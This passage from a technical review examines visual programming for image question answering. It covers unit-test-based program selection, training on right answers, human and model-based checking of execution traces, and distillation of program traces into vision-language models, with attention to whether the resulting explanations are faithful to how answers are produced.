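A lucky program is more likely to fail on a different picture. ViUniT therefore tests each program on new images for which it has an expected answer, in four steps:

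1. Llama 3 8B reads the question and writes descriptions of possible images, each with the answer that the image should give. For the dog question, it might write "a dog asleep under a wooden table" with the answer "yes".
2. A sampler picks one description for each different answer, then adds descriptions that differ as much as possible from those it has already chosen.
3. An image generator turns the chosen descriptions into pictures.
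4. The executor runs each candidate program on all the pictures. A program scores 1 for each expected answer, 0 for any other answer and −0.1 for a crash.

The program's overall score is the average over its K tests:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

In the main experiment, ViUniT generated five programs for each question, tested them on five pictures, and ran the highest-scoring program on the real photograph.

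The supplement gives the example "Are there any plastic tables in the picture?" One candidate program returns "yes" if the detector finds anything plastic or any table. This logic is wrong, and the program returned "yes" for all five test images, although the expected answer was "yes" for only three. A second candidate searches for "plastic table" and returns "yes" if it finds one. Its logic is sound, but it also returned "yes" for all five images, presumably because the detector accepted tables of any material.

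The third candidate passed all five tests and won. It finds the tables, then for each one calls `verify_property` on the whole picture instead of that table's crop. It might therefore give a wrong answer when a wooden table is next to a plastic chair. Slightly faulty code that worked with the available modules thus scored higher than cleaner code that didn't. Choosing the faulty code is reasonable if the aim is a right answer, but the score measures the program and its modules together, not the logic alone.

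### What the tests changed

Panagopoulou and colleagues report an average gain of 11.4 points over generating a single program. They used GQA and two benchmarks, Winoground and SugarCREPE, that ask whether a sentence matches a picture. Their main results count crashes as failures, but the supplement also has results with a fallback. These are the averages over the three benchmarks:

| Generator and method | Crash counts as failure | Fallback after a crash |
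|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, one program | 35.1 | 48.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, most common answer of five | 43.3 | 49.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ViUniT | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| CodeGemma-7B, one program | 41.3 | 47.4 |
| CodeGemma-7B, most common answer of five | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| CodeGemma-7B, ViUniT | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, one program | 41.9 | 48.4 |

With the fallback, ViUniT's average gain over a single program falls from 11.4 points to about 1.8, and its lead over GPT-4o mini falls from 7.7 points to about 1.3. Most of the 11.4-point gain therefore comes from choosing programs that run. Choosing such programs still matters for explanation, because the program shown is then almost always the one that produced the answer.

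The human grading gives better evidence about logic. Among programs that gave right answers, the share with an average grade above 1 fell from 23% to 14%, which is probably the 40% reduction that Panagopoulou and colleagues report. The share with a grade of 2 or worse fell from 14% to 5%. The most common flaw changed from incorrect logic to missing checks, such as not confirming that a list has any items before taking the first one. If the two groups were independent samples of 100 programs, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 23% to 14% about one time in ten, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

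In another check, people inspected 40 programs that had failed their tests but given the right answer on the real image, and judged 65% of them unreliable. A failed test was therefore a useful warning that a right answer was lucky, but about a third of the warnings were false alarms.

Some false alarms probably come from faulty tests. Three annotators judged whether the expected answer was right for each of 300 generated images. By majority vote, it was right for 75% of the images overall and 68% on GQA. The most common reason for a wrong answer was that the image generator had left out an object. If the expected answer is that a dog is under the table but the image has no dog, a correct program will fail the test.

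### Tests that are correct but miss the mistake

*ViUniT* acknowledges in its supplement that its tests may miss subtle logical errors. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), which deals with ordinary code, says that a test must be valid, meaning that its expected output is right for the task, and that it should also make faulty code fail. A picture of an empty room, with the expected answer "no", is a valid test for the dog question, but the invented program passes it. Only a picture with a dog somewhere other than under the table exposes the missing relation.

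ViUniT's sampler includes a test for each candidate answer, so there will normally be at least one "no" picture, but it can be the empty room. If one in five test pictures has a dog in the wrong place and the pictures are independent, the chance that five tests all miss the mistake is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Panagopoulou and colleagues also tried giving Llama the program, which might help it write tests aimed at a particular weakness, but tests written from the question alone led to better choices of program once there were enough programs and tests.

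Research on ordinary code suggests that the difficulty is general. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared the verdicts of machine-generated and expert-written tests and found almost no agreement beyond chance (a kappa of 0.07). Kappa was only 0.09 on the subset where people had verified that the generated tests were correct. Faulty code passed mainly because the tests didn't cover the whole problem, not because the tests were wrong. Visual tests have the same problem, and their results also depend on an image generator and the modules.

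An alternative is to check the program's steps instead of its output. Wu and colleagues trained one model, the critic, to follow a program's execution step by step and locate the error, and another, the refiner, to fix it. They created the training data by inserting errors into correct programs. In principle, a critic could detect that the dog program never looks for a table, even when its answer is right. The reported gains of up to 3.2% across six datasets are in accuracy, so they don't show how often the critic detects such errors.

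### Training on right answers

Lucky programs cause a further problem when researchers use right answers to train the generator. Khan and colleagues did this because no large collection of correct visual programs existed and writing one by hand would have taken too much work. They treated CodeLlama-7B as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses actions. Here the action is to write a program z for the question q. With x for the image and y for the answer supplied by the benchmark, the reward is

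R(x, z, y) = 1 if φ(x, z) = y, and 0 otherwise

Training minimises the average of R × (−log π(z | q)), where π(z | q) is the probability that the policy writes program z for question q. The reward R is either 0 or 1, so this amounts to sampling many programs, discarding those with wrong answers and fine-tuning CodeLlama on the rest. The fine-tuned model then writes the next batch. For GQA, Khan and colleagues used about 10,000 questions, 100 from each of roughly 100 types.

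| Benchmark | CodeLlama-7B before | CodeLlama-7B after | GPT-3.5, untrained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 50.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| Omnilabel (locating objects from descriptions) | 37.3 | 42.4 | 40.0 |
| Winoground | 41.3 | 52.7 | 45.6 |
| SugarCREPE | 43.5 | 58.7 | 48.9 |

Training on GQA alone also raised accuracy on VQAv2 from 46.6% to 61.0%, so the generator evidently learned more than GQA's typical answers.

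But the reward doesn't distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that happens to give the right answer. With the invented figures for yes/no questions, 36% of the programs kept for training after one round of filtering would be wrong, down from 50% before filtering. Further rounds should reduce that share again, as long as correct programs earn the reward more often than wrong ones.

Rewarding right answers becomes a problem when a wrong program gives them more often than a correct one. For example, a correct dog program might give the right answer 65% of the time because its modules are poor at judging "under", while the program that ignores the table gives it 75% of the time. Each round of training would then favour the wrong program.

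Khan and colleagues found that the first round of training improved accuracy on GQA but further rounds reduced it, which they attribute to the reinforcement of flawed reasoning. They solved most of the problem with a small amount of human work. For each question type on which training accuracy was falling, they found a program with flawed reasoning, corrected it by hand, and gave the generator the corrected version as an example for later questions of that type. Accuracy then held up over repeated rounds.

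Even with these corrections, results on some question types were worse after training than before. Khan and colleagues list 16 such types, of which they label 13 as yes/no. Two more ask for a choice between options. To explain the decline, they imagine a generator whose programs return "yes" and "no" equally often, on questions whose correct answers are also evenly split. They say it would earn the reward about 25% of the time. The correct figure is 50%, because the program can match the reference answer on either "yes" or "no", and this makes their argument stronger.

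One of the paper's success stories contains this kind of flaw. For the question "Is metal used to make the fence on the sidewalk?", GPT-3.5's program checks the fence's material and position but does not return the right answer. The trained CodeLlama's program looks for any metal fence and ignores the sidewalk. It returns "yes", which is correct for that photograph, and the paper presents the example as an error that training fixed.

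The reward doesn't favour programs that show their steps either. For "Is the weather partly cloudy or cloudless?", GPT-3.5's program checks for each kind of weather separately and returns "unknown". The trained generator produces a direct-query program, which passes the whole question to the question-answering module and returns the right answer. Its logic isn't wrong, but a reader learns less from it than from the failed program.

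Panagopoulou and colleagues replaced the reward for right answers with one based on ViUniT's tests, so training needs no reference answers. A program gets the full reward if its test score is at least 0.8, and otherwise a reward equal to its score. Accuracy was 1.3 points higher on average than with the answer-based reward, although it was about two points lower for CodeLlama on Winoground. The average share of programs that crashed dropped from 14.5% to 11.8% for CodeLlama and from 11.7% to 4.7% for CodeGemma. The human graders checked programs chosen by the tests, not programs from the retrained generators, so it is unclear whether this reward reduced the share of right answers that came from wrong programs.

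## Can people use the program to find and repair mistakes?

Gupta and Kembhavi say that VisProg's users can check a program and step in when it goes wrong, but only tests with people can show whether they manage this in practice. Most faulty visual programs finish without raising an exception, the Python error message that would make the task easy by naming a line. When Khandelwal and colleagues ran ViperGPT with the same functions for every benchmark, 98% of its GQA programs finished without an exception, but only 44.0% of the answers matched the reference. A language model that judged the answers more leniently accepted 52.6%.

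The last column below gives the smallest possible share of wrong answers that were silent errors, assuming every crashed program counted as a wrong answer. The first three rows use the language model's judgements.

| Benchmark | Programs that finished | Right answers | Wrong answers without an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 98% | 52.6% | at least 96% |
| OK-VQA | 99% | 57.1% | at least 98% |
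| A-OKVQA | 96% | 61.7% | at least 90% |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 86% | 52.9% | at least 70% |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 79% | 36.0% | at least 67% |

An exception doesn't always point to the mistake. Wu and colleagues show a ViperGPT program for the question "What item of furniture is not large?" One line should select a crop of the image, but it gets the crop's position in a list instead, which is 0. Python raises the exception on the next line, where the program tries to query that number as if it were an image. Exceptions of this type made up 42% of the runtime errors in Khandelwal and colleagues' GQA run.

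Training can stop a model's programs from crashing but leave errors that don't cause a crash. *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* (2024) reports on small language models that learn to write visual programs. On GQA, programs from one of these models, Qwen-Coder-0.5B, crashed only when the model worked from a few examples in its prompt. After training, its programs mainly failed by not answering the question or by breaking the API's rules. To find such faults, a person has to compare the question, the code, the trace and the photograph.

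### Rewriting instructions after reading the trace

Gupta and Kembhavi used VisProg's visual rationales, which show each step of a program in pictures, to find the steps that caused its failures. They read about 100 rationales for each of four tasks. On GQA, wrong programs were the largest source of failures. On NLVR2, they estimated that a better question-answering model could improve performance by up to 24%. The weak point in labeling people and objects by name was the module that gets a list of candidate names from GPT-3, and in image editing it was the module that selects which object to change.

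The rationales let VisProg's own designers locate errors, and Gupta and Kembhavi also tested whether they help with repair. Someone read the rationales for the labelling and editing tasks, reworded the instructions to avoid the errors, and ran VisProg again. The labelling score is F1, which counts an object as correct only if both its box and its name are right.

| Task | Instructions | Images | Original wording | Reworded |
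|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling objects by name | 100 | 46 | 63.7 | 75.7 |
| Editing pictures | 107 | 65 | 59.8% correct | 66.4% correct |

The gain in the editing task was about seven more correct pictures. In the labelling task, the F1 score for the boxes alone rose by only 4.3 points, so most of the improvement came from better names. One new instruction used "most recent CEO of IBM" instead of "CEO of IBM", which gave GPT-3 a more precise query. Another replaced "item" with "kitchen appliance" to give the detector a more definite target.

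Gupta and Kembhavi compared the reworded instructions only with the originals. A user who saw only the finished picture, with the wrong executive's name on it, might also have thought to add "most recent", and a second attempt with any new wording will sometimes succeed. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the rationale from the benefit of trying again. Some repairs do seem to need the rationale. One reworded instruction contained "table-merged", a category name used by the segmentation model that few users would guess without seeing the model's output.

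### Clear steps and undetected failures

In an earlier experiment, Hu, Andreas and colleagues did test people's ability to detect errors (*Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, 2018). They built a module network that chooses a module such as `Find` at each step and displays a heatmap of the image with the words it is using. They trained one version with correct module layouts supplied by experts and another from the answers alone. For comparison they used MAC, a network that also displays heatmaps and words but repeats the same kind of step twelve times, without named modules.

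Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated the clarity of 200 examples from each model from 1 to 4. In a separate test, workers saw the steps without the final answer and judged whether the model had answered the CLEVR question correctly. Half of the 200 examples per model were failures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Clarity | Failures and successes told apart | Accuracy on CLEVR |
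|---|---|---|---|
| Module network, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Module network, answers only | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the named modules much clearer than MAC's steps, though this may be partly because MAC used more steps. But people scored lowest at detecting failures in the network with the clearest steps, and their score there is compatible with guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network learned to imitate the experts' layouts without solving the questions that way, which would make its steps plausible but unfaithful.

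People did reliably better than chance only with the network trained on answers alone. Its lead over MAC is small enough to be luck, so the study is only weak evidence that modules help people catch mistakes, though it is good evidence that modules look clearer. Even 62.5% accuracy would be of little use on CLEVR, where that network is wrong only 7% of the time. If people recognised successes and failures equally well, then in every 1,000 answers they would flag 44 of the 70 wrong ones and 349 of the 930 right ones, so only about one flag in nine would be justified.

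Joint training may also have made these networks' heatmaps misleading. ViperGPT's detector returns image crops, which should be easier to check than heatmaps, but Hu and colleagues' result is a reason to test whether they are.

### A controlled test with arithmetic

The closest controlled comparison of program-style explanations with ordinary text did not involve images. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 university students ten worked solutions each to school arithmetic problems. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and name the faulty step if it wasn't. Each student saw one of four formats: plain text, text that the student could step through, a diagram of linked values, or pseudocode with a panel showing the current value of each variable.

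| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The 14-point gain in finding the faulty step is encouraging for those who want to show users a program and its trace. The code probably contributed little, because interactive text did almost as well and the differences between the three interactive formats were not statistically significant. All three formats repeated the problem next to the solution, summarised its numbers and gave each variable its own colour, and these features would be easy to add to a visual program.

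The verdict scores can mislead because nine of every ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Finding the faulty step is a better measure because students can't do it by always giving the same verdict. Zhou and colleagues also probably misreported some statistics, since they print identical overall test results for verdicts, faulty steps and time, although their comparisons between pairs of formats differ across the three measures.

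The errors in the study differed from those in a visual program. Some were miscalculations, which Python doesn't make. The students also had all the information they needed in the text, whereas checking `find("muffin")` means looking at the photograph for muffins that the detector missed.

### What checking costs

For a short program, reading the code is the smaller part of the work. Wu and colleagues examined programs from their training data and found that 68% contained no loops. A loop makes the trace much longer than the code. ViperGPT's program for "Drink with zero alcohol" calls two networks for each drink until it finds one without alcohol. With n drinks on the table, a reader may have to check as many as

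1 + 2n

results, counting the first call that finds the drinks. For twelve drinks that is 25 results, and each name requires a look at the corresponding crop.

The form of the trace matters too. A text log records a crop as four numbers, such as left 0, right 500, upper 375 and lower 0, which are hard to compare with a photograph until software draws the box. A mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, is even harder to read as text because it has a value for every pixel. VisProg's page of pictures solves this problem but takes more room and can't be searched like text. Code may also be hard for some readers to follow. Zhou and colleagues' students rated the pseudocode highest for engagement, but the paper suggests that those unfamiliar with code may have found it harder to interpret.

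People can often check an answer about a photograph faster by looking at the photograph than by reading the program. For example, someone asked how many muffins each of two children can have can count the muffins. For simple questions, then, the trace is mainly useful for finding out why an answer is wrong. It could help people notice wrong answers when a question is slow to answer unaided, for example because it concerns forty objects, a measured distance or a hundred photographs.

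### An experiment with visual programs

Some user research on visual question answering has compared people who see explanations with people who don't. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) asks participants whether the system's answer is correct and how well they think it recognises shapes, colours, materials and the general scene. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) concerns quality scores meant to give context for a VLM's explanations. Measures like these would suit generated programs, but neither VisProg's rewriting experiment nor Hu and colleagues' study shows what a program and its trace add when people can already see the answer.

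To settle this, a study could randomly assign people to four groups. All would see the photograph, the question and the system's answer. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also see the code, the third the code with an illustrated trace, and the fourth a written chain of thought. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the trace helps beyond the code, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether the code and trace together help more than ordinary text.

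The questions should be hard to answer at a glance and should include wrong programs, wrong module outputs and wrong programs that happened to return the right answer. Participants would say whether the answer was right, locate any fault and try to repair it. Since a person can score well by always saying "wrong", as in the arithmetic study, the main measure should give equal weight to right and wrong answers:

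balanced accuracy = (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

Anyone who always gives the same verdict scores 50%. Participants would also state a probability p that the system's answer is right, to measure whether their trust is calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often the system is right. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. An explanation that made people more confident in both right and wrong answers could raise their ratings of the system without improving this score.

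A study would need roughly 360 independent judgements per display to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct verdicts. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same person aren't independent. Hu and colleagues had 200 per model, which is why their intervals are so wide. The study should recruit programmers and non-programmers separately and record how long they take, since catching a few more errors may not justify doubling the checking time.

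### Letting another model read the trace

Software can read a long trace more easily than a person can. Wu and colleagues' VDebugger does this using text alone. It receives every line that ran, every change in a variable, the returned value and any exception. Its critic estimates the probability that the program is correct. If the estimate is 0.5 or lower, the critic marks a stretch of code and its refiner rewrites only that stretch. The program then runs again, and this continues for up to three rounds.

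In their example, a program has to determine whether some skiers wear jackets of the same colour. The trace shows two different colours in the list, but the program returns "yes". The critic marks the last line, and the refiner corrects the comparison. The program raised no exception, so a debugger that relied on error messages would have missed the mistake.

The table shows results with programs written by CodeLlama-7B. TallyQA is a counting benchmark, and the RefCOCO scores measure how much the predicted and true boxes overlap. The averages cover six datasets.

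| | Critic's accuracy without trace | With trace | Faulty programs fixed, with trace | Score before debugging | After, without trace | After, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 69.6 | 73.9 | 47.7 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 46.3 |
| TallyQA | 56.3 | 72.1 | 10.3 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| NLVR2 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 15.1 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| RefCOCO | 71.9 | 80.9 | 27.2 | 56.2 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Average | 66.5 | 74.1 | 31.8 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 53.8 |

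The trace clearly helped the critic recognise faulty programs. People checked 59 GQA examples and found that the critic had also marked the right place in 74% of them. The trace barely helped with repair, since an average of 30.7% of faulty programs were fixed without it. A trained debugger given only the question and the code accounted for more than half of the improvement in the final scores. The trace's contribution may be even smaller, because Wu and colleagues report two scores for VDebugger on RefCOCO+, 52.3 and 53.9, and the average in the table uses the higher one.

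A trace is also of little use to a model that hasn't been trained to use it. Wu and colleagues gave execution feedback to two existing debugging methods that rely on prompting alone. With CodeLlama-7B, both lowered the average score, from 51.7 to 51.4 for one and 48.7 for the other. VDebugger, by contrast, also improved programs written by larger models, and raised GPT-3.5's score on NLVR2 by 4.9 points. Three rounds of debugging added 56% to the 3.08 seconds that a question normally takes, mostly because the program had to run again.

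The critic learned what a correct program looks like from programs that had given the right answer, but some of those had faulty logic. Wu and colleagues read 100 programs from each training set and found that, among those labelled correct, 16% were wrong for GQA and 40% for the true-or-false sentences of NLVR2. These mislabelled programs could have taught the critic to approve faulty logic, which may help explain why its accuracy was lowest on NLVR2.

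The critic doesn't receive the image, so it can find contradictions within the trace but can't check the trace against the image. If a detector finds seven muffins where there are eight, the trace is still consistent and contains no contradiction for the critic to find. Wu and colleagues propose, as future work, giving the debugger visual information.

Sometimes a wrong module output leaves a sign in the text. For "Is this a bookcase or a bed?" the detector found a bookcase and a bed that wasn't there, so the program returned "bookcase or bed". The critic rejected this strange answer. A first rewrite of the program failed for the same reason. A second had another network choose the better-fitting word, which gave "bookcase". This answer was right, but the detector had not improved, and the trace doesn't explain how the other network chose.

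Repairing the detector itself requires training. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* describes CLOVA, a system in which a language model looks for the faulty step and then either revises the program or collects new data to train the vision model responsible. The paper criticizes this approach because the language model is not guaranteed to find the right step and each visual error requires more data.

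## Does the explanation survive when programs are used to train another model?

Running a generated program for every question is slow, and the program may crash, so some researchers run programs only to prepare training data. They turn the traces into written explanations and train a single VLM, the student, to produce the same kind of text. This is a form of distillation, training one model to reproduce what another model or system does. The trained student answers without a program, an interpreter or a detector, though it can still write sentences that look like a trace.

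### How Visual Program Distillation works

Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Program Distillation*, introduced a method of this kind, VPD, which prepares each training example in four steps:

1. PaLM-2, a Google language model, writes five candidate programs for a question, using an API adapted from ViperGPT's.
2. The executor runs each program on the image and records every call to a vision model, with its inputs and outputs.
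3. The system discards programs that crash or whose answer doesn't match the reference answer. If several remain, it keeps the one that PaLM-2 scored highest.
4. PaLM-2 rewrites the trace as a short chain of thought, guided by 20 handwritten examples.

The prompt that Hu and colleagues print gives PaLM-2 a machine-written caption of the image along with the question, so that it can fit the program to the picture. VPD's programs therefore depend on the image, unlike ViperGPT's.

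Sampling five programs instead of one raised the success rate on GQA by 45%, but only 38,000 of the 86,000 training questions got a chain of thought. When no program returns the right answer, the student model trains on the answer alone.

The student learns to answer and to explain as two separate tasks. With i for the image, q for the question and f for the student, these are

f(i, q, p) → y

f(i, q, s) → c

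Here p is an instruction such as "Answer with a single word or phrase", y is the answer, s is an instruction to explain, and c is the chain of thought. Training minimises the sum of the errors on the two tasks.

In the first task, the student gives a short answer without taking the chain of thought c as input or writing any steps. Hu and colleagues obtained their benchmark scores this way. To get an explanation, a user has to run the student again with the other instruction, and that explanation could in principle end in a different answer.

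### The case for distillation

Hu and colleagues trained two VLMs this way, PaLI-3 (5 billion parameters) and PaLI-X (55 billion). For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions and answers without the chains of thought. TallyQA's complex questions require counts that depend on relations or attributes, and POPE's questions are about whether an object is in the picture.

| Benchmark | PaLI-3, answers only | PaLI-3, VPD | PaLI-X, answers only | PaLI-X, VPD |
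|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 59.7 | 61.3 | 63.3 | 64.9 |
| TallyQA, complex | 70.4 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| OK-VQA | 56.7 | 57.5 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| A-OKVQA, open answers | 57.6 | 56.5 | 61.5 | 62.7 |
| POPE | 87.7 | 88.6 | 88.9 | 88.8 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. Over all ten tests, the chains of thought added an average of 0.7 points for PaLI-X and 0.5 for PaLI-3.

The PaLI-X student was also much more accurate than visual programs on all four benchmarks where Hu and colleagues compared them. The chains of thought added at most 1.6 points, so most of that lead probably comes from PaLI-X itself and from training on the reference answers.

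The practical advantages are larger. On the same hardware, writing and running a program took 8.9 seconds per question, while the student answered in 0.8 seconds. The student also needs only one model in memory and runs no code that could crash.

Three people rated each of 600 answers from PaLI-X trained with VPD. Among the answers that came with an explanation, 87.2% were factual, meaning that every step was true of the image and the world, and 97.8% were consistent, meaning that each step and the answer followed from what came before. These figures were 14.6 and 10 points higher than for PaLI-X trained without the chains of thought.

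Hu and colleagues conclude that VPD leads to "more faithful and consistent answers". Their raters compared the text with the photograph and checked its logic, but could not compare it with the student's computation. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) treats faithfulness to the image and faithfulness to the model's computation as separate properties, because a step can match the image without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

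### From a trace to a sentence

One of VPD's training questions asks which side of a chair a bookshelf is on, and identifies the chair as the one to the left of the vase. The numbers below give the top, left, bottom and right edges of a box on a scale from 0 to 999.

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Trace of the program | Boxes for four chairs, two vases and one bookshelf; a line placing the chair at 603 467 771 549 to the left of a vase; a line placing the bookshelf to the left of that chair; the output "left" |
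| Training text by PaLM-2 | Boxes for one vase, one chair and the bookshelf, then "Therefore, the bookshelf is to the left of the chair" |
| Student's answer about a knife in another picture | A box for the knife, 55 693 412 884, and a statement that the knife is on the right |

The trace accurately records the run. PaLM-2's text is still true of that run, but it omits three chairs and a vase, so a reader can't tell that the program had to choose a chair.

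That choice matters because the program is faulty. According to a comment in the code, it should use the chair closest to the vase. It has a line for finding that chair but never uses the result. Instead, it compares the bookshelf with the last suitable chair in the detector's list. In this photograph, the last chair happened to be the closest. If the detector had listed the leftmost chair last, the program would have answered "right". The program passed VPD's filter because its answer was correct, and the training text contains no sign of the fault.

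No detector ran for the knife. PaLI-X generated the four numbers one after another, just as it generated the words around them. A reader can still check a good deal of the result:

| Statement | Can a reader check it against the photograph? |
|---|---|
| There is a knife in that box | Yes, by drawing the box |
| The box is on the right side | Yes, because it runs from 693 to 884 across the image |
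| A count, such as "there is 1 tennis ball" in another of the student's answers | Yes, by counting |
| The student located the knife before settling on "right" | No |
| The student would have answered "left" if it had located the knife on the left | No |

The last two statements would follow from a program's code, but for the student model they are claims about what happens inside a neural network.

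The difference matters most when the answer is wrong. When asked how many yellow buses were in a picture, the student wrote that there were two buses and neither was yellow, so the answer was 0. The picture had a third bus, partly hidden, which was yellow. Hu and colleagues say the rationale shows that the student made the mistake because it missed the hidden bus. If a detector had returned two boxes to a program, that diagnosis would be certain. With the student it is a reasonable guess, because the student could have arrived at 0 in some other way and written a count to fit. The text does help the user, who can see at once which statement is false.

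The trace is faithful to the program that ran because executing the program produced it. The student is a different system, so the text it later generates may not be faithful to how the student reaches its answers.

The student can depart from its training programs, as Hu and colleagues' experiment on hateful memes shows. The program had a VLM describe the picture and PaLM-2 judge the description. For one meme, the description didn't mention that the people in the picture were black, so the program's explanation didn't either. The student gave a better explanation that did mention it, drawing on visual information missing from the program's steps.

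Training a model on programs doesn't always remove the guarantee that the program produced the answer. *Visual Program Distillation with Template-Based Augmentation* trains small models to write programs, and an interpreter still runs them to compute the answer.

### Fact and the fidelity of a correct program

Gao, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Fact*, argue that VPD's training texts contain too much irrelevant detail. Their method also keeps programs that return the right answer, but it edits the traces before training on them:

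- Pruning removes code that didn't run, such as the branch of a condition that was not met.
- Merging keeps only the last value of a variable that a loop changes repeatedly.
- Bridging looks for logical gaps between sentences and has a language model fill them. A small network finds the gaps, having learned from passages of text in their original order and in shuffled order.

A final filter gives each rationale to several end-to-end models. The rationale scores +1 for each model it helps correct a wrong answer, −1 for each model that stays wrong, and 0 for each model that is right both with and without it. Gao and colleagues keep rationales with a total of at least 0. If a rationale states the answer, as VPD's training texts do, a model could pass this test by copying that answer.

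With OpenFlamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, Fact scored 32.4 on GQA, compared with 30.9 for training on answers alone and 30.8 for VPD. On TallyQA's complex questions, Fact scored 65.7, training on answers alone 61.8, and VPD 62.5.

Gao and colleagues claim that a program-based rationale that produces the correct answer "guarantees the fidelity of its reasoning process". They argue that the trace leads to the program's own answer and that anyone can verify the code. This supports the trace's fidelity to the program, but it does so whether or not the answer is correct. A correct answer also does not guarantee sound logic. Panagopoulou and colleagues found flaws in up to a third of the programs that answered correctly, and VPD's bookshelf program is another example of flawed logic producing a correct answer.

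In its main ablation, the paper calls the filter for right answers "faithfulness" and reports that adding it raises the GQA score from 30.1 to 30.8. It describes the 30.1 model as trained on unfiltered traces, but that model's scores on all eight tests are identical to the paper's scores for OpenFlamingo with no extra training. The comparison therefore probably measures the effect of training in general. The model trained on filtered traces did no better on GQA than one trained on answers alone.

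Editing also makes the text a less complete account of the run. Gao and colleagues say a rationale should explain "why it is, rather than why it is not", so they don't record a condition that turned out false. But a false condition can determine the answer. VPD's rewriting also omits a negative result, in a program that counts cars with their brake lights on. The trace lists three cars, with "yes" for two and "no" for the third, while the training text mentions only the first two. A reader who thinks the answer should be 3 can't tell whether the program missed the third car or rejected it.

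Pruning was nevertheless the most useful edit for training. By itself, it raised Fact's GQA score from 30.9 to 31.7, while merging and bridging each raised it to 31.1 when used alone. The program that best trains a student model can therefore differ from the one a person needs to check a result.

The opposite risk with bridging is that the language model may add a step the program never took. *Compress-Distill* (2026), which concerns shortening chains of thought for training, warns that a rewriting model can corrupt a step while leaving the answer correct. The example still looks well formed, and the student model learns to imitate the error.

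### Do students depend on the steps they write?

Someone could test this by letting the student model write that there are tennis balls in three boxes, deleting one of the boxes, and checking whether its count changes. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report such a test.

The closest experiment is in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which studied VLMs that write the coordinates of objects into a chain of thought, much as VPD's students do. Whenever a model wrote a coordinate, the researchers replaced it with a random one and had the model continue from the altered text. Any later sentence could then depend only on the false position or on the image itself. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two benchmarks test spatial reasoning, and CountQA tests counting.

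| Model | MultihopSpatial | SpatialMQA | V\*Bench | CountQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeVGR, before reinforcement learning | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| TreeVGR, after reinforcement learning | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| iVGR | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepEyes | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Yan and colleagues' model, coordinates added after object names | −1.6 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| Yan and colleagues' model, coordinates after "Let's look at" | −3.6 | −2.5 | −4.2 | −3.9 |

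The four existing models barely used their coordinates, except that two of them did when counting. Putting the phrase "Let's look at" before a position in the training text made a model rely more on that position.

Yan and colleagues also randomised coordinates in the training data. As the share of random coordinates rose from 0 to 100%, the model almost stopped relying on its own coordinates, and the drop on MultihopSpatial shrank from 3.6 points to 0.15. Accuracy stayed about the same on the spatial and perception benchmarks, and only counting got steadily worse. A student can therefore learn to answer spatial questions about equally well from true and false positions, so a good score on such questions is poor evidence that it uses the positions it writes.

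These chains of thought came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and annotated points, not from programs, so the results may not carry over exactly to VPD. A small drop also doesn't prove that the original coordinate was useless, because a model given a nonsensical position can go back to the image. With those reservations, the boxes in a VPD student's text seem most likely to matter when the student is counting objects.

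Two other studies give mixed evidence on whether answers depend on the visual steps in a chain of thought. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports that altering the visual steps left answers nearly unchanged, while altering the text changed them significantly. In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), less accurate intermediate boxes were associated with larger drops in answer accuracy on disturbed images. The answers may depend on the boxes, but disturbing an image could also make both the box and the answer worse.

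A student can also describe a step that never happened. Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, trained a teacher on reasoning that included extra images, such as enlarged crops, and then trained a student that received only the original picture. In one example, the student correctly identifies a baseball bat and refers to a "zoomed-in view", although no zooming took place. Yang and colleagues explain that the student inherited the phrase from the teacher's format, so a reader who took it literally would be wrong about how the system worked. The student nevertheless learned something useful about where to look, as its attention overlapped more with the relevant part of the image than the attention of a model trained on text alone did (0.27 against 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match). It was also more accurate than its teacher.

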